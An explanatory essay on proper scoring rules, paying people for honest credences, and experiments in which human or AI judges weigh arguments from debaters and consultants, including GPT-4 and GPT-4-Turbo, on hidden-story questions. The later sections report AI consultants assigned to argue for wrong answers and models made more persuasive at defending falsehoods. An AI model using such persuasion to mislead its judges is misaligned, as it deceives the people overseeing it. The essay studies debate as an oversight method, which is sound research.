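To see why the two rules disagree, suppose an engineer will act on a judge's answer only if the judge's confidence in it is above some threshold. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of 90%, for example, means that acting on a wrong answer is nine times as bad as failing to act on a right one. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, a proper score is a weighted sum of the losses such users would suffer across all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds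 equally. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the log score weights a threshold *θ* in proportion to 1/(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), which is about 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%.

In the example, 74% of the answers are right, so engineers with thresholds below 74% should act on them and engineers with higher thresholds should not. The judge who says 95% misleads engineers with thresholds between 74% and 95%, while the coin-flipper who says 50% misleads those between 50% and 74%. If all thresholds have equal weight, the coin-flipper does more damage, because the coin-flipper's range is 24 points wide and the judge's is 21. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 100%, enough to make the overconfident judge score worse.

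The choice of rule therefore depends partly on what the verdicts are for. If they will inform many ordinary decisions, where mistakes in either direction do moderate harm, the Brier score's equal weights seem reasonable. If a confident verdict can trigger an action that is hard to reverse, the log score comes closer to measuring what people care about.

### Other arguments for each rule

One argument for the log score comes from betting. Suppose a judge stakes all her money on every question, splitting it between the two answers in proportion to her credences, and whatever she puts on the correct answer doubles. Each question multiplies her money by twice her credence in the correct answer, so the base-2 logarithm of her money changes by exactly her log score plus one. The coin-flipper breaks even. After 100 questions, the judge who says 74% has multiplied her money by more than 100,000,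 and the judge who says 95% has lost nearly all of it. A judge who stakes everything on a wrong answer is ruined and has nothing left to bet with, which gives a practical meaning to a score of minus infinity. (Few judges will ever bet in this way, of course.)

José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a score should be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. He proved that, under some regularity conditions, only the log score and simple rescalings of it are both local and proper. Gneiting and Raftery call his premise debatable, since atmospheric scientists have wanted to give credit for near misses. His argument doesn't favor the log score in a two-answer debate, because the probability of the correct answer fixes the probability of the other one, so every rule is local. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014)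 argues for the log score from how much extra information ought to help a predictor. With only two possible answers, its central axiom also fails to single out the log score, since it allows any convex function that treats them alike.

Besides its finite range, the best argument for the Brier score is its symmetry. A judge whose real credence is 90% but who reports 99% raises her expected penalty by 0.0081, the same amount as if she believed 99% and reported 90%. Savage showed that the quadratic rule is essentially the only one with this property. Under the log score, the exaggeration adds 0.21 bits and the understatement 0.10. Symmetry is a debatable advantage, because someone worried about judges who are too easily convinced may want to penalize exaggeration more.

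More recently, the philosopher Sophie Horowitz suggested evaluating credences by the guesses they support, and Gabrielle Kerbel turned this into a score, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes. Suppose a judge with credence *c* in answer A has to guess either A or an event whose chance she knows, and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She guesses A whenever the chance is below *c*. If she gets one point for a correct guess, her average score is 1 − (1 − *c*)²/2 when A is true and ½ − *c*²/2 when it is false. Apart from the constants, this is minus half the Brier penalty. The result depends on weighting all chances equally, the same assumption that produced the Brier score from the engineers' thresholds.

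### Accuracy as epistemic value

Some philosophers use these scores, which they call epistemic utilities, to say what makes a credence good in itself, apart from any decision or payment. Veritists think that accuracy is the only basic source of this value. For them, the ideal credence is 100% in every truth and 0% in every falsehood, and a score measures how close a person comes to it. Richard Pettigrew, who has defended this view, also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of it, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011).

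James Joyce used the idea in 1998 to argue that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Suppose a judge gives 60% to A and 60% to B when exactly one of them is correct. Her two Brier penalties add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is correct. If she had given 50% to each, the total would have been 0.50. She could have been more accurate however the bridge question turned out, which seems a good reason to call her credences irrational. A theorem shows that, for every strictly proper and continuous measure, incoherent credences always have an alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth is, and coherent credences never do.

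Joyce's conclusion depends on how inaccuracy is measured. Suppose exactly one of three answers is correct, and inaccuracy is the sum of each credence's distance from the truth, without squaring. Giving each answer a third then produces a total inaccuracy of 4/3, while giving all three 0% produces 1, so the incoherent credences are more accurate whichever answer is correct. Philosophers who want Joyce's conclusion therefore need a reason to reject this measure, and much of the dispute is over whether they have one.

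Joyce's 1998 conditions required that averaging two equally inaccurate sets of credences always gives a more accurate set. Patrick Maher replied that Joyce's reasons support only the weaker claim that averaging never makes things worse, and that the theorem fails if we assume only that. In 2010, Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew offered conditions that single out the Brier score, but they assumed that inaccuracy depends on Euclidean distance, which squares the differences, and so ruled out plain distance without arguing against it.

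Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia also arrived at the Brier score in 2010, from the premise that inaccuracy depends on differences between credences and the truth. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that inaccuracy could depend on ratios instead, which would allow a logarithmic measure based only on credences in true claims. On that measure, a judge who gave 100% to A and 100% to B would have a perfect score. The debate experiments that use the log score avoid this because judges have to divide 100% between the answers.

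Later arguments mostly defend strict propriety and leave the choice of rule open. Robert Williams and Pettigrew start from Frank Ramsey's remark that if we are to have the same confidence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best confidence is the share that are. For the two judges above, this means that when 74 answers in 100 are right, always reporting 74% should score at least as well as always reporting any other number. The linear rule fails this test because always reporting 100% would score higher. The Brier and log scores pass. Joyce argued in 2009 that any coherent credence could be the only rational response to some evidence, such as learning the exact chance of an event, so under a good measure, someone with that credence shouldn't expect another to score just as well. Alan Hájek objected that some claims may not have chances. Mathematical claims are an obvious example,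 and researchers run debates about mathematics.

Researchers can give some questions more weight than others and keep a scoring rule proper, but Ben Levinstein showed that the weight can't depend on the answer. Suppose researchers decide that doubting a true warning is twice as bad as believing a false one, so they double the Brier penalty whenever the warning is true. A judge who is 50% sure of the warning would then get the best expected score by reporting 67%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that researchers can build unequal penalties into a proper rule by deriving it from an asymmetric convex function.

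Graham Oddie objects that these measures mostly ignore how close a false belief is to the truth. If a flag has one star, someone certain that it has two seems nearer the truth than someone torn between two and three, but most proper scores give the second person the better score. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two possible answers, because only one of them is wrong, but it would if debaters argued over several possible numbers or dates.

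Veritists also have to explain why evidence matters. A judge who gives 95% to the correct answer because she liked one debater's tone scores the same as a judge who gives it 95% because she noticed that workmen had repaired the crack in the bridge. Veritists reply that the rules for following evidence can be derived from the aim of accuracy, since a person who ignores evidence should expect to be less accurate. Christopher Meacham doubts that these derivations are compatible, because they rely on different principles of rational choice, some of which may not be about accuracy. Even if they are compatible, they support a general policy of following the evidence, and the score on a single question still doesn't show whether the judge followed it.

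## Paying for truthful reports, and what risk attitudes do to them

A payment scheme is incentive-compatible if the payee does best by reporting truthfully. Paying a judge in proportion to a strictly proper score is incentive-compatible if she is risk-neutral, that is, if she cares only about her average earnings. Many people are instead risk-averse, meaning they will accept a lower average payment in return for a safer one.

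### How risk aversion changes a report

Suppose researchers pay a judge in the Harrow bridge experiment 100[1 − (*r* − *x*)²], where *r* is the credence she reports in answer A, and *x* is 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is. This formula turns the Brier score into a reward. Liu and Saona use it in an example about an investment analyst. If the judge's real credence is 0.75 and she reports it, she earns 93.75 if A is correct and 43.75 if B is, an average of 81.25. If she reports 0.5, she earns 75 for certain. A risk-neutral judge reports her real credence, but a sufficiently risk-averse one would prefer the certain 75 from reporting 0.5.

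She can also report something in between. To find her best report, we need her utility function, which gives the value she places on each amount of money. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of the payment is worth the same to her. Leaving out a constant, her expected utility is

0.75 log[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + 0.25 log(1 − *r*²),

which peaks where 3(1 − *r*)²(1 + *r*) = *r*²(2 − *r*), at *r* ≈ 0.66. The last column of the table gives the certain payment that she would value as much as the gamble.

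| Report | Payment if A is correct | Payment if B is correct | Average payment | Certain payment of equal value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 | 77.5 |
| 0.66 | 88.4 | 56.4 | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| 0.50 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

By reporting 0.66 she gives up less than one unit of average pay and cuts the gap between the two payments from 50 to 32. For any smooth utility function *u*, her best report satisfies

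*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*′(payment if A is correct)/*u*′(payment if B is correct),

where *p* is her real credence and *u*′ is the value of one more unit of money at that payment. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, gives a condition of this kind. A judge who leans towards A earns more if A is correct, so an extra unit is worth less to her in that case. The last fraction is therefore below 1, and the odds she reports are too close to even. Here her real odds are 3 to 1 and she reports about 1.9 to 1.

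A judge who is truly at 0.50 still reports 0.50, because that report pays the same whichever answer is right. If a debate moves her from 0.50 to 0.75, the researchers record a move from 0.50 to only 0.66, or 16 points instead of 25. She also looks underconfident, since answers she marks at 66% are right 75% of the time. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because differences between groups shrink too.

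Raising the payment to make judges try harder can distort their reports more. Liu and Saona model risk aversion with exponential utility, under which a person's caution depends on the absolute size of the sums. With a risk-aversion parameter of 0.01, the judge's best report under the payments above would be 0.68. If the researchers multiplied every payment by ten, it would fall to 0.55.

These distortions depend on the judge considering the experiment's payment separately from her other money. If the judge with logarithmic utility counted it as an addition to savings of 10,000, her best report would be 0.749, which is almost identical to her actual belief.

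### Paying in chances of a prize

One remedy is to pay the judge with a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money that varies with her score. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) turns a proper score into such a scheme. After the judge reports her credence, the researchers reveal the correct answer, calculate her squared error, and draw a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She wins the prize if her error is smaller than the number, so a smaller error gives her a better chance of winning.

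The judge with a credence of 0.75 has a 93.75% chance of the prize if she tells the truth and A is correct, and a 43.75% chance if B is. Her overall chance is 81.25%, compared with 75% if she reports 0.5. The figures are the same as before, but they are now chances of a single prize. Her expected utility is the utility of winning nothing, plus her chance of winning times the extra utility of the prize. Her utility function affects how much she wants the prize, but not which report gives her the best chance of it. A judge with logarithmic utility should therefore report 0.75.

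Hossain and Okui trace the idea to Roth and Malouf, who in 1979 suggested paying people in lottery tickets. They also discuss an objection from Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, who found in 1999 that lottery rewards didn't make people behave as if they were risk-neutral, and worked much worse than money. When Hossain and Okui tested their binarized rule on events whose probabilities participants could know, reports were closer to the correct probability than under the quadratic payment. When participants instead reported the expected value of a random quantity, the two rules did equally well.

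The binarized rule still depends on how the judge treats probabilities. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), an experiment on motivated reasoning about news, participants earned points that raised their chance of a $10 bonus. The paper notes that this scheme doesn't require risk neutrality but does require people to treat probabilities linearly, so that a rise from 40% to 50% is worth as much to them as a rise from 90% to 100%. A single binarized question needs only the weaker condition that the judge combines her two possible chances of winning into one overall chance and wants that chance to be as high as possible.

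Edi Karni proposed another prize scheme in 2009. The judge reports her credence in A, and the researchers draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below her report, she wins the prize if A is correct. If it is above, she enters a lottery for the prize in which her chance of winning equals the number. Her report therefore sets the lowest chance of winning at which she would swap her bet on A for the lottery. Suppose her real credence is 0.75 but she reports 0.60. If the number is 0.70, she gets a 70% chance of winning when she could have kept a bet that she thinks has a 75% chance. If she instead reports 0.90 and the number is 0.80, she keeps the 75% bet when she could have had an 80% chance in the lottery. She can't gain from either kind of misreport, whatever her attitude to risk.

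If a judge believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, her overall chance of winning under Karni's mechanism is *rp* + (1 − *r*²)/2. A report that is off by *d* therefore lowers that chance by *d*²/2, compared with *d*² under the binarized rule. For the same prize, Karni's mechanism gives her half as much incentive to report her exact belief.

*Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two versions of Karni's mechanism. In the declarative version, the participant states a number. In the clock version, the lottery's chance of winning rises until the participant prefers it to the bet, or until it reaches a randomly drawn number. The clock version was more accurate when enough participants were naive. Participants were more likely to follow the best strategy under it, and the process ended before some naive responses could be recorded.

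### Correcting the report or the payment

Researchers can also keep the quadratic payment and correct the reports afterwards, using a method that Offerman and colleagues proposed in 2009. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) describes this method as eliciting beliefs with an ordinary proper rule and then testing for misreports due to risk attitudes or distorted probabilities. In the bridge experiment, the judge would first report her credence in answer A, and then the chance of drawing a red ball from bags whose contents she can see. If she reports 66% for a bag in which 75 of the 100 balls are red, the researchers would read her 66% for answer A as 75%.

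This correction doesn't depend on any theory of why she shades her reports, but it assumes that she shades a belief about an argument the same way as a known chance. It also works only if different beliefs produce different reports. If she reports 50% for every bag with between 30 and 70 red balls, her 50% for answer A could reflect any belief from 30% to 70%.

If researchers already know the judge's utility function, they can instead change the payment so that its utility to her equals a proper score. Liu and Saona credit this method to Fang and colleagues (2010). With logarithmic utility and the log score, the payment is proportional to the probability she gave to the correct answer. Her expected utility is then her expected log score plus a constant, so she does best by reporting her true beliefs.

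That payment is the linear rule, which rewards risk-neutral judges for exaggerating. Researchers who wrongly assumed logarithmic utility would therefore lead an honest risk-neutral judge to report far too much confidence. Liu and Saona solve the problem for exponential utility by showing that a payment *s* is proper for an agent with risk aversion *θ* exactly when the transformed payments *e*^(−*θs*) are the tangents of a positive concave function, much as the tangents of a convex curve give Savage's proper rules. Researchers still have to know *θ* to use this result.

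Liu and Saona also find that only two kinds of money payment are proper for every degree of risk aversion when there are two possible answers, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. One pays the same whatever the judge reports. The other pays a fixed higher amount if the answer she calls more likely is correct and a fixed lower amount if it isn't. With the second kind, researchers can learn which answer she favours, but not by how much. To learn her exact credence without knowing her risk attitude, they need something like the binarized rule's lottery.

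### What people report when they see the odds

By 2022 experimental economists had come to prefer the binarized rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people reported truthfully under it. They asked participants about chances they had given them, so that they could compare each report with the truth. Undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen, along with the chance that the computer had picked the red one, for example 8 in 10. They then used a slider to report that chance. Each did this ten times and could win $8 under the binarized rule. Anyone who understood the task and wanted the prize should have repeated the number on the screen.

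Each version of the experiment had about 60 participants. All of them read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but the amount of other information varied by version. In the version with full information, moving the slider showed participants their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. Another version added a calculator that combined the two chances. In a third, participants saw no figures, and in a fourth, they read a description of how the researchers would award the prize.

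| What participants saw | False reports, all chances | False reports, when the chance was not 50% | Of which moved towards 50% | Of which moved towards the nearer end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| The same, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| A verbal description only | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

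(The last two columns are also percentages of all reports on uneven chances. The remaining false reports were on the wrong side of 50%.)

People who saw exactly how the rule rewarded honesty were about twice as likely to misreport as people who saw no figures. The errors averaged about 17 points. Only 15% of participants with full information were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those with no figures. In another version, participants began without figures and learned their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

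The payoffs show why reports closer to 50% are tempting. If a participant is told there is an 80% chance that the urn is red, reporting 80% gives her a 96% chance of the prize if it is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% gives her 91% and 51%. This looks like giving up 5 percentage points to gain 15, but the loss is four times as likely as the gain, so her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. Some participants said afterwards that they reported 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

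Danz and colleagues estimate that about 38% of the false reports on uneven chances came from the task itself, for instance from confusion, and about 25% from failing to combine the two chances. They attribute the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. They also had people choose the pair of chances they liked best, without asking them to report a belief. A large majority failed to choose the best pair, and their choices again moved towards the middle.

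Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports or the pull towards 50%. Participants' measured willingness to take gambles predicted neither. It didn't predict them under the quadratic payment either, where theory says it should. Showing the payoffs raised false reports on uneven chances there too, from 25.6% to 39.2%. If risk aversion isn't the cause, adjusting a payment for a judge's measured utility function may fix the wrong problem. A correction based on her reports of known chances would be less vulnerable to this error, because it doesn't require knowing why she misreports.

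The pull towards the middle can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which students stated their chances of finishing first in a group of four. Men were 15 points more confident than women with the same performance when students had no figures about the payoffs, but the gap was 4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they had them. In the urn task, the researchers estimated that reports on chances of 20% and 80% moved an average of 29% of the way to the middle. If debate judges did the same, an average rise from 50% to 80% would be reported as a rise to about 71%.

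The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data, so it can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Danz and colleagues consider telling participants only that honesty gives them the best chance, but find it awkward to recommend incentives that participants can't see. They offered the details on request to the 60 participants who had seen no figures, and one asked. The verbal description is a compromise, and it produced false reports at close to the same rate as showing no figures.

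Another response is to stop paying for accuracy. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared unpaid reports with the binarized rule and with a prize mechanism similar to Karni's. Both paid methods took significantly more mental effort than unpaid reports. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, concludes that the theoretical advantages of such methods don't always lead to better data. But in earlier experiments that Danz and colleagues cite, incentive-compatible payments worked better than badly designed ones, which still worked better than no payment.

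The urn task may also make payment look less useful than it is. The correct report was on the screen, so participants could copy it without effort. A debate judge has to read the arguments and work out what she believes, and a reward may persuade her to do that. Danz and colleagues also asked for harder judgments, after participants had seen balls drawn from the chosen urn. For these judgments, 33% of reports with full information were more than 15 points from the correct probability, compared with 25% to 28% in most of the other versions. The effect was in the same direction as in the easier task, but smaller.

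### Judges with a stake in the answer

All of these payment schemes assume that the prize is worth the same to the judge whichever answer is correct. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts an old example in which that assumption fails. A woman believes that her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose it would be worth twice as much. Under the binarized rule, her best report, *r*, satisfies *r*/(1 − *r*) = 2 × 0.10/0.90, which gives about 18%. She would overstate his chances without deceiving herself or wanting to deceive anyone else.

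Paying in chances of a prize doesn't help here, because the prize changes in value. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation, and cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can elicit a stakeholder's credence without complete knowledge of her utility function. They think the limitation is unlikely to matter when the uncertain event is a random draw in a laboratory. It is also unlikely to matter for a question about a science fiction story. It could matter for the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used, since a judge who refused a vaccine may badly want a claim about its dangers to be true.

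Political questions raise the same difficulty. Democrats and Republicans report very different chances of winning the next election, even when they are paid for accuracy. *Identification of misreported beliefs* points out that the two groups may really disagree, or may hold similar beliefs and exaggerate their own party's chances. Some may do so to show support for their party. In a persuasion study, an argument that seems to change a partisan's belief may only have made her exaggerate less.

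Tsakas proposes a test that adds one choice. After the participant reports her party's chance of winning under the binarized rule, the researchers offer her two coin tosses. In the first, one side of the coin gives her the prize and her party's campaign a donation, and the other side gives neither. In the second, one side gives her the prize and the other gives the campaign the donation. The donation makes a win for the party a little more likely, so if she picks the first toss, she wants the prize more in a world where her party wins, which would have led her to report too high a chance. If she picks the second, her report was too low, and if she is indifferent, it was truthful. The test shows the direction of the error but not its size. It also needs an event that the researchers can influence, so it wouldn't work for the cause of a bridge closure in 1931.

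The later paper shows how to recover the belief itself by asking about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband is equally likely to get an experimental drug or a placebo. The researchers ask his wife how likely it is that he got the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she no longer cares which he took, so ordinary payments can elicit both answers. If she answers 25% and 56.25%, she must put his overall chance of recovery at 20%, because that is the only weighting that makes her answers average to the 50% chance of a placebo. She therefore puts the chance that he takes the placebo and recovers at 25% of 20%, or 5%. Dividing this by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%, which is her belief about his chance of recovery without the drug.

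For questions about the past, Tsakas suggests using evidence that may be unreliable, such as a diagnosis from a doctor who could be a charlatan. The theory is elegant, but participants have to report conditional probabilities, which are harder to think about than the original question.

### What AI experiments pay for

Experiments with AI advisers use simpler schemes, and some pay nothing for accuracy.

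| Experiment | Reward | What it encourages | What it doesn't reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hourly pay, plus a leaderboard of average log scores | Honest credences and short sessions, but sometimes gambling for rank | Nothing in money for being right |
| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | $4.50, plus $0.50 for the correct choice | Picking the more likely side | Honest confidence |
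| Liu, Salvi and colleagues | Higher earnings for right answers in a quiz | Picking the more likely answer, even against the adviser's advice | Honest confidence |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Nothing for the attitude stated | Finishing the study, and self-expression | Accuracy, since there is no answer key |

Michael and colleagues paid their judges the same hourly rate regardless of their scores, so the judges had no financial risk to avoid. The researchers relied on a leaderboard to motivate them and asked them to maximize their average score over all their debates. A judge who followed that instruction should have reported her real credence, but one who mainly wanted to rank first might have had reason not to.

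Suppose a judge has one debate left, the leader has finished, and she needs a score above −0.2 to overtake. She is 70% sure of answer A. If she reports 70%, she scores at most −0.51 and stays behind. If she reports 90%, she has what she believes is a 70% chance of scoring −0.15 and taking first place. Exaggerating lowers her expected score from −0.88 to −1.10, but that doesn't matter to her if she cares only about finishing first. A leader may instead have reason to understate her confidence. If any score above −1.5 keeps her in first place, reporting 50% guarantees it with a score of −1, while an honest 70% would score −1.74 if she was wrong.

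The incentive to gamble is weaker early on, when many debates remain and nobody knows what score will win. Michael and colleagues don't report that anyone gambled. But ranking judges by a proper score doesn't guarantee that honest reports give them the best chance of winning, and the paper's proof that honesty is the best strategy covers only judges who maximize their average score.

The bar graph of possible scores may also have affected their judges' reports. Danz and colleagues found that figures of this kind drew people's reports towards the middle when a prize was at stake. With no money involved, the graph may instead have helped judges, as the researchers intended. Every judge saw it, so we can't tell from the experiment which effect was stronger.

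Judges also had an incentive to save time, which the score didn't measure. Michael and colleagues had set the penalty for continuing low enough that a judge who was 90% sure would gain from another round even if it raised her confidence by only two percentage points. Judges still often stopped too early, and the researchers suspect that they hadn't accounted for the effort of judging another round. They suggest stronger rewards for correctness as one solution. Six of the 19 participants were also members of the research team, so they had an interest in the experiment that other judges wouldn't share, though they had no stake in whether A or B was correct.

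Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues paid participants for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. This is the only kind of money payment that encourages truthful answers at every degree of risk aversion, so risk attitudes shouldn't distort the choices. But the payment didn't depend on the confidence rating. A participant who was 55% sure of a side and one who was 95% sure of it would both do best by choosing it, and either could then report any level of confidence without losing money. The ratings may well be honest, but the payment gave participants no incentive to make them so.

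The 50-cent bonus was also a weak reason to read carefully. If closer attention raised a participant's chance of being right from 60% to 80%, it added 10 cents to her expected bonus, which is what she earned in 20 seconds at the study's base rate of $18 an hour. The researchers set a minimum time for each turn of the debate, which probably did more than the bonus to ensure that participants read it.

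In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, participants who answered more questions correctly earned more. This gave them a reason to resist a persuader who argued for a wrong answer, so their mistakes are harder to attribute to politeness. As in the detective study, though, payment depended on their answers and not on their confidence ratings.

Either team could have rewarded honest confidence by asking judges for a credence and paying for it under the binarized rule, explained in words instead of a table of payoffs. If judges report before and after a debate, the researchers could pay for one report chosen at random, so that judges can't use the second to hedge against the first. *The Fake News Effect* describes paying for one random round as the most broadly incentive-compatible arrangement, although its own experiment added up points across rounds to give participants a clear measure of their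 performance.

No such scheme is possible for the policy attitudes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, because they have no correct answer. Unpaid ratings avoid risk aversion and hedging, and a participant with no money at stake has little reason to lie about a policy she cares about. But she also has little reason to think hard before moving the slider, or to resist moving it in the direction that seemed expected of her after the conversation.

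## Judge accuracy in debate and in consultancy

A judge who starts with no view on a two-answer question and learns nothing from the advisers will be right about half the time. In experiments that hide the text from the judge, accuracy well above 50% therefore comes mostly from what the advisers told her.

### The hidden-story debates of 2023

Michael and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to show that debate helps judges find the truth on a realistic task. Two earlier studies using the same collection of stories had found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns. The judges in those studies could skim the story for 90 seconds, and the debaters never had to defend their claims for long. Michael and colleagues instead hid the story and let the judge decide when to end the debate.

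The 19 participants, 12 of whom were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, completed 413 sessions. The advisers were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
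| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The 10-point difference between human debate and human consultancy had a p-value of 0.04, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time if the formats were equally good. Adjusting for differences in skill between judges raised the p-value to 0.0487. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the first debates. The participants therefore had plenty of practice with human debates and little with consultancies, which may have widened the gap.

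Debates were also cheaper to judge. They were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text.

The researchers read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 in each human format. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but only if they notice it. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater failed to use important evidence well. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because more skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes. They add that dishonest debaters would improve as well.

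With GPT-4 as the adviser, judge accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

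### Why most average scores fell below a coin flip's

Each judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who assigned 50% to each answer without continuing would score −1. Only the judges of human debates scored higher than that on average, although judges in every setting were right at least 74% of the time.

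The published averages can be used to separate, roughly, how much the penalty lowered scores from how much confident errors did. The last column below gives the score of a hypothetical judge with the same accuracy who always reported that accuracy as her confidence and received no penalty.

| Setting | Average score | Penalty for continuing | Score without the penalty | Same accuracy, constant honest confidence |
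|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | −0.89 | 0.09 to 0.14 | −0.81 to −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 | 0.15 to 0.20 | −1.09 to −1.04 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4 debate | −1.20 | 0.14 to 0.19 | −1.06 to −1.01 | −0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | −1.16 | 0.16 to 0.21 | −1.00 to −0.95 | −0.72 |

(The ranges allow for two ways of counting rounds, with or without the first.)

Without the penalty, the GPT-4 consultancies score the same as a coin flip or slightly better, and the other two low-scoring settings remain just below it. The penalty therefore explains most of the gap between these settings' scores and −1. But −1 is a low standard for judges who are right three times out of four. Compared with the imaginary judge, judges in the three weaker settings lost between 0.2 and 0.3 bits per session because their confidence didn't match their accuracy. Judges of human debates lost between 0.12 and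 0.17 bits. These figures understate the loss, since a judge who was more confident on easy questions than on hard ones could have beaten the imaginary judge.

A few errors are enough to cause losses of this size. One wrong verdict at 99% confidence cancels the advantage over a coin flip that a judge gains from almost six correct verdicts at the same confidence. Judges in consultancy still picked the right answer far more often than they would have by chance, but they lost the benefit by being too sure of their wrong answers and by taking a long time to decide.

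### AI debaters in 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI advisers on the same kind of story. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a language model picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds and 900 words in total. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

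| Judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were again 10 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. The difference was significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions between rounds (p = 0.048). Accuracy in debate was the same with or without questions, which surprised the researchers because questions let judges direct the debate to whatever confuses them.

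Khan and colleagues found that a model judge became more accurate as they made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate as they did the same for consultants. They suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so optimizing them for persuasiveness mostly improved their defence of wrong ones.

Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate would still help if the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, and used only models as judges. Debate beat a consultancy with a 50% honesty rate on every task. They also compared debate with a harder baseline, a judge answering alone. On tasks with hidden texts, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though judges did better still when they could read the text. On the other text tasks, it helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 gained significantly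 from debate (p = 0.037), while Gemini Pro 1.0 did not (p = 0.1). When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, it was less accurate than when it answered alone.

Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so the 2024 percentages are out of date. The choice of baseline is still an open question, because the apparent benefit of debate depends heavily on what researchers compare it with.

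### How accuracy depends on the consultant's honesty

Let *h* be the consultant's honesty rate, *T* the rate at which judges follow correct advice, and *D* the rate at which they follow incorrect advice. When the adviser is honest, the judge is right if she follows the advice, which contributes *hT* to her accuracy. When the adviser is dishonest, she is right if she rejects it, which contributes (1 − *h*)(1 − *D*). So

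accuracy = *hT* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *D*),

and at an honesty rate of 50% this becomes (1 + *T* − *D*)/2.

In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, *D* was 0.40 and overall accuracy was 74%. If the consultants were honest in exactly half the sessions, *T* must have been about 0.88. For GPT-4 consultants, *T* was 0.74 and *D* was 0.13. The table shows what would happen at other honesty rates if judges kept responding the same way.

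| | *T* | *D* | Accuracy at *h* = 50% | At *h* = 70% | At *h* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultants | 0.88 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-4 consultants | 0.74 | 0.13 | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| A judge who believes every adviser | 1 | 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

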